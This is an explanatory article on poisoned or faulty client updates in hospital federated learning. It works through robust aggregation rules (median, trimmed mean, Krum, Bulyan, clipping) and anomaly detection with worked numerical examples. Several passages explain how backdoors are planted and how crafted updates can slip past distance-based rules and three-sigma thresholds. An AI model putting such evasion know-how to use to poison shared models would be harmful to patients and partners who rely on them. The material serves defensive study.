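# Harmful client updates in federated learning: detection before aggregation and contractual remedies

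## How can one partner's update harm a jointly trained model?

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In medicine the organisations are mostly hospitals. Few of them see enough patients to train a good model alone, and privacy law makes it hard for them to send records to one another. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model to outline brain tumours using scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents, a collection no single hospital could have assembled.

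In federated learning, every participant helps train a model that all the others will use. A hospital with mislabelled scans, faulty software or an intruder on its network can send an update that makes the model worse for everyone, and the party that combines the updates cannot look at the scans behind them. Protection comes partly from technical checks on the updates and partly from the contract among the hospitals.

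### A training round

The organisations that train are the clients, and the party that runs the central server is the coordinator. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics*, describe the usual cycle, or round:

1. The coordinator sends the current model to the clients.
2. Each client trains that model further on its own data.
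3. Each client sends back its update, the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it received (or the new parameters themselves, which amounts to the same thing).
4. The coordinator combines the updates into one change to the shared model. This step is aggregation.
5. The coordinator sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

Training takes many rounds. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, needed between 101 and 243 of them on three medical datasets.

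The standard rule for aggregation is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client i trained on mᵢ cases and sends the update Δᵢ, the coordinator changes the model by

p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ, where pᵢ = mᵢ / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ).

The weight pᵢ is the client's share of all the cases, so a hospital with 2,000 X-rays counts twice as much as one with 1,000. Some networks weight all clients equally. In *Real-world federated learning in radiology*, Bujotzek, Akünal and colleagues (2024) gave six university hospitals in the German radiology network RACOON the same weight, whatever their size.

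Averaging remains the norm, although researchers have proposed many alternatives. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 competition in which six of the seven aggregation methods were still weighted averages with adjusted weights. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen software platforms. All of them offered federated averaging, and eleven listed no defence against poisoned updates.

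### A few hospitals or a million phones

Much of the research on harmful updates concerns "cross-device" networks, which join a very large number of phones or sensors. Each device has a little data and an unreliable connection, and the server picks a random subset of devices for each round. A "cross-silo" network joins a few organisations, each with a large store of sensitive data, and all of them take part in every round.

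Clinical projects are cross-silo. Hospitals store the records and remain legally responsible for them, and each hospital holds too much of the total for the others to do without it. FLamby, a public benchmark that Malkani uses, contains seven healthcare datasets, each from between two and six institutions. The brain-tumour project, with 71 sites, is an outlier. One hospital among six affects an average far more than one phone among a million. If updates are weighted by number of cases, one hospital can even outweigh all the others combined. In FLamby's skin-lesion dataset, a single centre holds 53.4% of the training images.

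### Ten hospitals and one software upgrade

Suppose ten hospitals jointly train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and each hospital's update has equal weight. Partway through training, one hospital installs a software upgrade that swaps the labels in its data export, so X-rays showing pneumonia are labeled healthy and healthy ones are labeled pneumonia. The diagnoses in the clinical record are still correct, so nobody on the wards notices, and local training runs without an error message.

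For example, nine hospitals might send the values 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter. These add up to 9.0, so their mean is 1.0. If a tenth hospital sends −8, the mean of all ten is (9.0 − 8) / 10 = 0.1.

The model still moves in the right direction on this parameter, but at a tenth of the pace. If the tenth hospital had sent −19, the mean would have been −1.0, and the model would have moved in the opposite direction to the nine honest hospitals' updates. An average is a linear combination, so, as Malkani notes, a single corrupted institution can shift the model arbitrarily far.

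Swapped labels pull harder on a good model than on a poor one, which is why the tenth hospital sends −8 rather than −1. In a standard classifier, each X-ray's push on the parameters is proportional to the difference between its label (1 for pneumonia, 0 for healthy) and the probability of pneumonia that the model assigns. If a fairly good model gives true pneumonia cases a probability of 8/9, the difference with the right label is 1 − 8/9 = 1/9. With the swapped label, it is 0 − 8/9 = −8/9, which is eight times as large and points the other way. The same ratio holds for healthy X-rays given a probability of 1/9, with the signs reversed. At the very start of training, when the model gives every X-ray a probability of 1/2, the swap would only flip the sign, so the tenth hospital would send about −1 and the mean would be 0.8. These ratios hold for a single training step and drift when a client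 takes many steps before reporting.

The mean also depends on how the updates are weighted. If they were weighted by number of cases and the faulty hospital held half of all the cases, the mean would be 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−8) = −3.5.

A hospital that sends bad updates also deprives the model of the good ones it would otherwise have sent. Malkani measured this loss separately by training without the largest hospital. Accuracy fell by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points on the skin-lesion data and by 15.0 to 19.1 points on a four-hospital heart-disease dataset, depending on the combining rule. Blocking a bad update therefore does not restore the model the partners would have had with good updates from that hospital.

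### Causes and effects

The −8 could have had other causes. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish data poisoning, where someone deliberately alters the training records and lets training run as normal, from model poisoning, where someone interferes with the training or the resulting parameters. Altering the parameters gives an attacker more freedom, because the update can then be any number, not just one that training on some dataset would produce.

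Honest faults can produce harmful updates without an attacker. Malkani lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging pipelines and label-mapping errors, and the software upgrade is another such fault. The remaining cause is intrusion, where the hospital is itself a victim because an outsider has taken over its machine and can tamper with its data or parameters.

The coordinator receives the same −8 in every case, so the cause makes no difference to the average. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) points out that a server without access to the sites' data can hardly establish how a flaw got into the model, let alone which site introduced it. The cause will still matter a good deal in any contract that specifies who pays.

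Harmful updates also differ in how they affect patients. The easiest effect to notice is a general loss of accuracy, as in the ten-hospital example, where the detector gets worse for everyone. This loss will show up on any reasonable test set.

Harm to one group of patients is harder to detect. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an insider corrupts a pneumonia detector so that it misses cases in one demographic group. Overall accuracy barely changes, and doctors may attribute the missed cases to known disparities in care. An accidental error could also harm one group more than others. If the hospital with the swapped labels were the only one in the network that treats many children, the harm would probably fall mostly on children.

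A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, such as a small mark in the corner of an image. On all other inputs the model performs about as well as before. *Secure yet fragile*, a 2026 study of federated medical imaging models, simulated backdoor attacks. Under federated averaging, the backdoors worked on up to 99.93% of marked images in one benchmark dataset and up to 100% in another. Some other training methods resisted backdoors on one dataset but not on another.

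### Threat models

Whether a network is safe depends on what we assume could go wrong. A threat model is a written statement of those assumptions. Chen and colleagues divide it into the adversary's aim, knowledge and capability. Three items matter most for a hospital network.

The first consideration is the number of bad clients, because most defences are guaranteed to work only against up to f bad clients out of n. In the ten-hospital example, f = 1. In a network of four, one bad hospital is a quarter of the members.

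Attacks also differ in what the malicious clients know. Every client knows its own data and the current shared model. Some attacks in the literature also require knowledge of the other clients' updates, which lets the attacker shape a harmful update to fall within the spread of the honest ones. A faulty hospital isn't trying to disguise its update, so its −8 stands out clearly from numbers around 1.

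Finally, partners can collude. Two partners who coordinate can each send a moderate update, whereas one acting alone would have to send an extreme update to have the same effect. If eight of the ten hospitals send 1.0, the other two can lower the mean to 0.1 by sending −3.5 each.

Published attacks often assume a great deal on all three counts. Chen and colleagues consider a network of 100 devices from which the server picks ten at random each round. An attacker must control about 70 devices to be 99% certain of having at least four of the ten. At that sampling rate, any given device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked five rounds in a row. When Chen and colleagues reran known attacks under more realistic conditions, the results became unstable and varied between datasets, and several attacks stopped working or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

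The instability may well carry over to hospitals, but the protection that random selection gives does not, because every hospital, including a bad one, takes part in every round. Instead, hospitals have the protection of knowing one another. McWeeney (2026), writing from the perspective of academic medical centres in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, considers a malicious individual inside such a centre a "low-probability scenario" and sees more cause for concern in federations with external partners.

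### What has gone wrong in practice

Clinical federations have reported faults, and the best-documented ones come from the brain-tumour federation FeTS. During training, Pati and colleagues monitored the shared model's performance on validation cases held back by the sites. This caught only errors large enough to visibly lower the global score. The team found subtler errors after training by looking for sites where the model scored unusually low. One of these, Site 48, had contributed 46 cases and had errors in its tumour outlines. The low score was still ambiguous, because the site's validation cases may have contained the same errors, and even a correct model would score badly against incorrect outlines.

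The shared model kept improving regardless, which Pati and colleagues present as evidence that federated learning is robust to poor data. The evidence is weak because Site 48 held less than 1% of the training cases. At that weight, an update of −8 among honest updates of 1.0 would lower the average only to about 0.92. Pati and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much better the model would have been without the bad data. They also report that training stalled at times because problems that nobody had yet identified were harming the global model.

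*Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025) reports a simulation with dental X-rays in which one client's labels or images were deliberately corrupted. That client trained more slowly and with larger errors than the others, and excluding it improved results slightly.

Zenk and colleagues report that an organiser of the later FeTS competition reviewed 1,201 test cases from 16 institutions and found major annotation errors in 125 of them (10.4%). The errors were empty or very noisy outlines, careless hand drawing, duplicate scans and badly aligned images. In 43 cases, annotators had apparently mistaken blood for active tumour. These were test cases, so they never entered an update, and excluding the faulty ones did not significantly change the competition's results. But the confusion over blood also appeared in the training data, and there is little reason to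 think that hospitals label more carefully for training than for testing.

RACOON had similar problems. Bujotzek and colleagues describe corrupted files, mismatches between scans and annotations, and some bad samples that automatic validation missed and they noticed only because the model did worse at particular hospitals. They call these samples "malicious data", but they responded by searching the data by hand for invalid samples, which suggests broken files rather than an attacker.

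None of these works records a deliberate attack on a working clinical federation. The attack results come from experiments in which researchers played the attacker. This is also true of Malkani's study, although its data were divided among hospitals as they are in reality. Abtahi and colleagues state that their eight scenarios are "not documented incidents".

The absence of documented attacks is only mildly reassuring. The FeTS partners trusted one another and inspected validation scores by hand, but a competent backdoor would not have changed those scores. Abtahi and colleagues judge, without having measured it, that an attack through one compromised institution would take more than a year to detect. Still, every documented case so far has been a mistake, so a consortium should probably prepare first for a mislabelled export.

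## How do robust averaging rules limit a bad update?

The faulty hospital cut the mean of the ten updates from 1.0 to 0.1, and changing the weights would not remove the danger. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can force any weighted sum to any value. If the coordinator computes λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ from the updates V₁ to Vₙ, the last client can produce the result U by sending

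Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

In the ten-hospital example, the tenth hospital would send 10U − 9.0 to make the average equal U. It must know the other updates to hit that target exactly, but it can ruin the model without knowing them by sending a large number. Researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine", after the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing, in which some of the generals are traitors.

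Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far a harmful client can move the result. A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad updates that can push its output arbitrarily far. For the mean of n updates, it is 1/n, since one bad update is enough. A rule that follows the honest majority can have a breakdown point of at most one half, because beyond that the bad clients are the majority. So with ten hospitals, the best rules can withstand four bad ones.

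A high breakdown point guarantees only that the output stays bounded. A coordinator that always returned zero would be immune to bad clients but would learn nothing, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. A rule's practical value depends on how close its output stays to the mean of the honest updates.

### One parameter at a time

To take the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and keeps the middle one, or the average of the middle two. The ten hospitals' values in order are −8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the faulty hospital had sent −8,000,000 instead of −8.

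To compute a trimmed mean, the coordinator discards the k largest and k smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With k = 1, −8 and 1.2 are removed, and the remaining eight values average 7.8 / 8 = 0.975. The result is slightly below 1.0 because trimming the top removes an honest value. Choosing k means guessing the number of bad clients in advance. If the hospital that sent 1.2 had also sent −8, trimming one value at each end would leave one −8 in the average and give −0.16. With k = 4, only the middle two values remain, and the trimmed mean becomes the median.

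Both rules normally count each client equally, whatever its size. This limits the damage from a large hospital's bad update, but it also gives a hospital with 46 cases as much influence as one with 2,000.

### The update as a whole

Other rules compare entire updates by their distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over all parameters, written ‖x − y‖. The geometric median is the point z that minimises

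α₁‖z − w₁‖ + … + αₙ‖z − wₙ‖,

where wᵢ is client i's contribution and αᵢ its weight. Squaring the distances would give back the ordinary mean. Without the squares, a distant update pulls no harder than a near one of the same weight. For a single parameter and equal weights, the geometric median is the ordinary median, here 1.0.

With many parameters, there is no formula for the minimum. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) approximates it with an old iterative method. The coordinator starts from a guess, divides each client's weight by the distance between that client's update and the guess, takes the weighted average as the new guess and repeats. If the first guess is the ten hospitals' mean of 0.1, the faulty update is 8.1 away and most honest ones are about 0.9 away. The first pass moves the guess to 0.88 and the third to 0.93, on the way to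 1.0. In the paper's experiments, three to five passes were enough. The paper's version triples the communication because it was designed for a coordinator that can obtain only sums of updates and must request a new sum at each pass.

The geometric median withstands bad clients as long as together they hold less than half of the total weight. This limit matters when hospitals weight updates by number of cases. In the skin-lesion dataset, one centre holds more than half of the training images, so the weighted geometric median would equal that centre's update, whatever it contained.

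Krum instead selects one client's update and discards the rest. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat a simpler rule, which selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose eight hospitals send 1.0, one sends −26 and its accomplice sends −2. The accomplice's total is 8 × 3² + 24² = 648 and each honest hospital's is 3² + 27² = 738, so the coordinator would pick −2. This works because the extreme update moves the mean of all ten updates to −2, the value the accomplice sent.

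Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. For n clients, of which f may be bad, it scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest updates and selects the one with the lowest score. In the collusion example f = 2, so each score uses six neighbours. The honest hospitals score 0 and the accomplice scores 54.

With the original ten values and f = 1, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its seven nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 has two neighbours at distance 0, four at 0.1 and one at 0.2, so it scores 4 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08. The most extreme honest updates, 0.8 and 1.2, score 0.32. The faulty update scores about 562 because even its nearest neighbour is 8.8 away. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

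The 2017 proof requires 2f + 2 < n, so protection against one bad client takes at least five clients. Many clinical networks are barely that large. Krum also discards most of the honest updates, so Blanchard and colleagues suggested Multi-Krum, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 9, it averages only the nine honest hospitals' updates and gives 1.0.

Rules that judge updates by distance can miss a large change to one parameter when a model has millions of them. Honest updates differ a little in every parameter, and the differences add up. If each of d parameters varies by about σ, an honest update typically lies √d × σ from the honest mean. An attacker can match the honest hospitals on nearly every parameter and put that whole distance into one. For a model with 1.3 million parameters and σ = 0.1, this allows a change of more than 100 in a single parameter. *The Hidden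 Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) therefore argues that proving convergence is not enough, since training can converge to a poor model.

The remedy it proposes, Bulyan, combines both approaches. The coordinator applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update from the pool each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected updates' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. With ten hospitals and f = 1, it selects eight updates and averages six values per parameter, and the result lies between 0.9 and 1.1 whichever eight it selects. Bulyan's guarantee requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so ten hospitals can allow for only one bad client, and fewer than seven cannot allow for any.

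### Clipping

Clipping keeps every update but limits its size. The coordinator replaces an update Δ with Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M), which leaves updates up to length M unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length M without changing their direction. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) justifies clipping on the grounds that an attacker who wants to outweigh everyone else has to scale up the update, which makes it long. Discarding long updates would be no more effective against an attacker who knows M and keeps the update just below that length.

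With M = 2, the −8 becomes −2 and the ten hospitals' mean is (9.0 − 2) / 10 = 0.7. Lowering M to 1.2 raises the mean to 0.78, but any lower limit also shrinks some honest updates. At M = 0.5, every honest value becomes 0.5 and the mean drops to 0.4.

Clipping limits the size of the average, but the average can still have the wrong sign. If six of ten hospitals sent −8 and the other four sent 1.0, the clipped mean would be −0.8. Clipping also gives only partial protection against backdoors. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports tests in which clipping reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 60% and 70% on three tasks built from Reddit comments and to about 43% on a dataset of tweets. Adding a little random noise lowered the rate on the tweets to about 35%.

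Centred clipping limits how far each update departs from a reference point v, usually the previous round's aggregate. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define it as

v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

where xᵢ is client i's update and τ is the largest departure that counts in full. If last round's aggregate was 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the nine honest updates pass unchanged. The faulty hospital's departure of −9 shrinks to −0.5, and the result is 0.95. The improvement over 0.7 comes from the reference point, because τ has to accommodate only the differences between honest updates and not their full size. A poor reference point costs accuracy at first. Starting from v = 0, one pass gives 0.4, and repeated passes approach 0.94.

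The table compares the rules for a group of ten hospitals. The "Cost" column gives the coordinator's computation per round for n clients and d parameters, ignoring constants and small factors.

| Rule | Result with one −8 | Bad clients allowed out of ten | Set in advance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0 | nothing | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 4 | nothing | nd |
| Trimmed mean | 0.975 | k, at most 4 | k | nd |
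| Geometric median | 1.0 | 4, at equal weights | nothing | nd per pass |
| Krum | 1.0 | 3 | f | n²d |
| Multi-Krum (m = 9) | 1.0 | 1 | f and m | n²d |
| Bulyan | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1 | f | n²d |
| Norm clipping | 0.7 | no fixed number | M | nd |
| Centred clipping | 0.95 | 1 | τ | nd per pass |

Computing time should rarely decide which rule hospitals choose. Ten clients have 45 pairwise distances, which a server can compute easily even for a large model. The number of distances grows roughly as n², which matters when thousands of phones take part.

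### What the guarantees promise

Most of the proofs assume that each client sends one gradient (how the model's error changes with its parameters) per round. The honest gradients are then independent, equally noisy estimates of the same true gradient. Hospitals train for many steps before sending an update and have different patients, so no clinical network fully meets these assumptions.

For Krum, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the selected update points, on average, within a fixed angle of the true gradient, so the error keeps falling. The proof requires the noise, meaning the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient, to be small compared with the gradient's length. For ten clients and f = 1, their formula requires 4.8 times the noise to be less than that length. The ten-hospital example meets this condition, since the honest values vary by about 0.12 around 1.0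 and 4.8 × 0.12 is about 0.6. Late in training the gradient shrinks towards zero while much of the noise remains, so the condition eventually fails. The proof therefore guarantees that Krum brings the model near a good solution.

Yin and colleagues derive how much accuracy a bad minority must cost. If n hospitals have N cases each and f of them are bad, no method can get the error in the parameters below roughly

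(f/n) / √N + 1 / √(nN),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from having a limited number of patients. The first is the price of not knowing who is bad, and adding hospitals doesn't reduce it if the bad share stays the same. With one bad hospital in ten, the first term is 0.1/√N and the second about 0.32/√N, so the unavoidable harm is smaller than the sampling error. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and the median does too if each hospital has enough cases.

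That result assumes that all cases come from one population, that the error function is bowl-shaped (strongly convex), and that the noise in each parameter is not too skewed or heavy-tailed. The second assumption does not hold for neural networks. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weaker assumptions about the noise, the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean is √d times that of the best possible method, where d is the number of parameters. For a network with 1.3 million parameters, √d is about 1,145.

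Some robust averaging rules can fail even when every client is honest, if the noise in their updates is skewed. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 16 clients with randomly shuffled data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Every client computed its update from a single image. With the median, geometric median or Krum, accuracy stuck at about 75%, the combined share of the two most common digits, because updates from rarer digits always looked like outliers. The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way. This failure is a concern for a hospital network, where a rare finding may be the one that matters. Larger batches make the noise more even, and Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the median or Krum may then be adequate for standard image tasks.

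Some guarantees are too loose to give a useful estimate of the error. The theorem for centred clipping applies when at most 10% of clients are bad. It bounds the mean squared error by a term that shrinks with repeated passes plus 4000 × δ × ρ², where δ is the share of bad clients and ρ² is the average squared difference between two honest updates. In the example of the ten hospitals, the second term alone allows a typical error of more than 3, but the actual error was 0.05. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

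Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give much tighter figures for Krum and the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after it was proposed. They define a robustness coefficient κ*, the worst-case ratio between two quantities. The numerator is the squared distance from the rule's output to the honest mean, and the denominator is the honest updates' own average squared distance from that mean. No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for one bad client in ten. Krum's lies between 0.8 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's, with nine updates averaged, between 0.5 and 2.6. (Their scores count one neighbour more than the 2017 version.)

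Because κ* compares squares, its square root gives the limit on distance. Multi-Krum's output can be at most 1.6 times the honest spread away from the honest mean, or about 0.19 in the ten-hospital example, whatever the tenth hospital sends. For Krum the limit is about 0.30. Multi-Krum's lower limit supports the practitioners who already preferred it. But the bound is a multiple of the honest spread, so it grows as the hospitals' data become more different.

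### Small biases that add up

A bad update can fall within the range of honest ones. The trimmed mean of the ten hospitals is 0.975 whether the tenth sends −8 or 0.8, and an honest hospital also sent 0.8. The reduction of 0.025 is small, but it can recur in every round.

Suppose that one parameter has reached its best value, so the nine honest updates scatter around zero, from −0.2 to 0.2. A bad client that always sends −0.2 makes the trimmed mean −0.025, and the parameter drifts. As it moves away from its best value, the honest updates push it back, and the drift stops when the two effects balance. If the average honest update grows by 0.1 for each unit of displacement, the parameter settles 0.25 away from its best value. If it grows by only 0.01, the parameter settles 2.5 away. The drift is therefore largest for parameters that the training data constrain only weakly.

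Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a rule uses only the current round's updates, and not what each client sent before, then for some problems its error stays at or above the order of δσ²/μ however long training lasts. Here σ² is the noise in honest updates and μ measures how strongly the data pull the parameters back toward the optimum. The median, trimmed mean, geometric median, Krum and Bulyan are all such rules. The formal result requires more than 22 bad clients at 100 rounds, so it does not strictly cover a ten-hospital network, but the arithmetic above requires only one bad client.

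The reply is to use history. In one round, a persistent attacker looks like an honest hospital with an unlucky sample of patients. Over many rounds the honest hospital's luck evens out, and the attacker's bias does not. With client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁,

where gₜ is the gradient in round t. With β = 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten rounds and cuts the variance of honest updates to about a tenth. The honest spread in the example falls from 0.12 to about 0.04, while a steady bias of −0.2 remains −0.2. It was less than two spreads from the centre and is now about five, so centred clipping with a small τ can cut most of it off. A bad client can ignore the instruction to average, but the protection comes from the honest clients' updates lying closer together.

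In tests where five of 25 clients attacked with small coordinated biases, every rule, including centred clipping, lost considerable accuracy without momentum. Momentum generally improved all of them, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. These tests used everyday photographs divided among simulated clients.

The theory assumes that the same clients are bad throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the lower bound applies to every algorithm if the bad clients can change from round to round. A hospital consortium registers every participant anyway, which prevents an attacker from posing as several clients. Temporary faults are a more likely problem. If ten hospitals each have one faulty week at different times during training, all ten count as bad under the theorem, although nine are healthy at any given time. Momentum also cannot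 distinguish a steady attacker from an honest hospital whose patients consistently differ from those of other hospitals.

### What newer rules change

Recent proposals mostly question two assumptions, that closeness to other updates is a sign of honesty and that the coordinator knows how many clients are bad. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) drops the first assumption but keeps the second. It gives each update a proximity score, which is high if the update lies near many others, and a similarity score, which is low if its closest neighbours are suspiciously alike, since colluding clients often send near-copies. The coordinator multiplies the two scores to get a weight for each update, sets the f lowest weights to zero, where f is the assumed number of bad clients, and takes a weighted average of the rest. The published formula does not work for f = 1, because the similarity score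 is then calculated from a group that contains only the client itself. That group has no variation, so every client gets a weight of zero. A ten-hospital network using the formula would therefore have to assume at least two bad clients.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can work even when most clients are bad. The coordinator computes a reference direction from a small set of vetted data and turns each update towards it, more strongly the further the update deviates. The method can tolerate a bad majority because the reference direction does not depend on what most clients send. However, the vetted data have great influence over the model, and somebody has to supply them.

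In *EnCAgg* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues address clients that alternate between honest and malicious behaviour. They argue that a fixed threshold discards honest updates when few clients attack and admits malicious ones when many do. Their method groups updates by density and uses a few clients known to be honest to identify the honest group. With nine honest hospitals, the coordinator would need two to four partners that it knows to be honest. The threat model also assumes that attackers don't know the aggregation rule, which is doubtful in a consortium where all partners receive a protocol stating the rule.

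All three report better results than older rules on standard image collections, and EnCAgg also does so on news recommendation. None reports such results on hospital data. Raj P V and colleagues observe that the methods are hard to compare because studies in this field use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and measures. An advantage of Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean for a small network with registered members is that the partners can check the rule's behaviour by hand.

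### Influence without a culprit

None of the older rules identifies a bad client, and exclusion under them is weak evidence of fault. The trimmed mean dropped the honest 1.2 along with the −8. In a model with a million parameters, almost every hospital will have an extreme value for some of them. Krum excludes nine of ten hospitals in every round, including eight honest ones in the example, while clipping excludes none. Pillutla and colleagues explicitly do not address what caused a corrupted update.

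Robust averaging has the advantage that the coordinator can protect the model from a bad update without accusing anyone. This becomes a problem if the consortium agreement lets the partners suspend or charge the hospital responsible, because they would need evidence against it. A median of 1.0 is no evidence against the tenth hospital. Krum gave that hospital a score of 562 and the others at most 0.32. If the coordinator had kept the score, it would at least be a reason to ask the hospital about its recent software upgrade.

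## How are suspicious updates scored and flagged?

Krum scores every hospital's update, selects one and does not use the scores again. A detector uses such scores to decide which clients to leave out. The coordinator computes an anomaly score from features of each update, such as its length or direction, and flags the update if the score exceeds a threshold. The coordinator can then exclude the flagged update, give it less weight, or hold it until someone has asked the hospital for an explanation.

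Most published detectors automatically exclude or down-weight suspicious updates, which suits a network of a million phones. In a network of ten hospitals, the coordinator can call the hospital that sent a suspicious update.

### Comparing clients with one another

Length is the simplest feature. The faulty −8 is eight times as long as the median update. SignGuard, one of the methods that Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) compare in *FLAegis*, flags an update if its length divided by the median length falls outside preset limits. Length does not measure direction, so a hospital that sent −1.0 would pass this check even though its update pushes the model backwards.

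Cosine similarity measures direction and ignores length. For two updates x and y it is

x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With a single parameter it can only be 1 or −1, and the faulty hospital gets −1 against each of the nine others.

Researchers disagree about which similarities are suspicious. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) explains that FoolsGold, an early method, assumes malicious clients produce similar updates. That assumption makes sense against colluding attackers, but FoolsGold would not flag a single faulty hospital whose update resembles no other, while nine honest hospitals with similar patients would look suspicious.

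Clustering methods sort the updates into groups and then identify the harmful group. FLAegis first replaces each parameter value with one of 45 symbols, which exaggerates small differences, and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients. It then applies spectral clustering, which infers the number of groups from the similarities. If there is more than one group, the coordinator splits the clients in two and excludes the smaller part. *STAR-FL* (2026) warns that the smaller cluster may not be the malicious one, so it also checks how similar each cluster's members are, on the theory that clients planting the same backdoor send unusually uniform updates.

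Mármol Campos and colleagues tested FLAegis with 50 clients on handwritten characters. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, it classified every client correctly under three of six attacks, including swapped labels. With no malicious clients, it classified only 76% to 82% correctly, so it excluded about a fifth of the honest clients. When 10% of clients used a subtler attack, it classified 73% correctly, compared with 90% for a detector that never flags anyone.

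FLAME, another older method, combines clustering with clipping and added noise. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested it against three backdoor attacks with ten clients per round. FLAME accepted between 16% and 50% of the malicious updates and rejected between 18% and 26% of the honest ones.

DnC, a spectral method, finds the direction in which the updates differ most (the first principal component) and measures how far each update lies along it. It then removes a fixed share of the clients, those with the largest values. The ten-hospital example has only one parameter and hence one direction, and the −8 update lies furthest along it. Because the share is fixed, a coordinator who removes one client in ten will remove an honest hospital in every round that has no bad one.

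### Why thresholds fail in small consortia

The usual outlier score is the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean, z = (x − x̄) / s. The three-sigma rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, because 99.7% of normally distributed values lie closer than that. In the ten-hospital example, the mean is 0.1 and the sample standard deviation is 2.85. The faulty hospital's value is 8.1 away from the mean, so the size of its score is 8.1 / 2.85 = 2.84, and the rule does not flag it.

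A more extreme update would not be caught either. Suppose nine hospitals send 0 and the tenth sends some positive value x. The mean is x/10, so the tenth hospital lies 9x/10 away from it. The squared deviations add up to 0.9x². Dividing by n − 1 = 9 and taking the square root gives s = x/√10, so the score is

(9x/10) / (x/√10) = 9/√10 ≈ 2.85.

The x cancels out because a larger error increases the hospital's distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. Disagreement among the other nine hospitals only lowers the score, so the maximum is 2.85 and a three-sigma rule never flags an update. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation raises the maximum to exactly 3, which still does not exceed the threshold.

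For n clients, the maximum score is (n − 1)/√n. A score above 3 therefore requires at least eleven clients, and with exactly eleven, the other ten must agree almost perfectly. Several bad clients make one another harder to flag. If f of them send the same value, none can score above √((n − f)(n − 1)/(nf)). The table gives these maximum scores.

| Clients | One bad client | Two identical bad clients |
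|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2.85 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 4.25 | 2.92 |
| 71 | 8.31 | 5.83 |

A federation the size of the brain-tumour project could use the three-sigma rule, but a network of six hospitals could not. If two of the six sent harmful updates, even a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations would miss both.

The remedy is to measure spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which the suspect update cannot inflate. The MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. In the example, the median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and here gives 0.148. The faulty hospital then scores 9.0 / 0.148, or about 61, while no honest hospital scores above 1.4.

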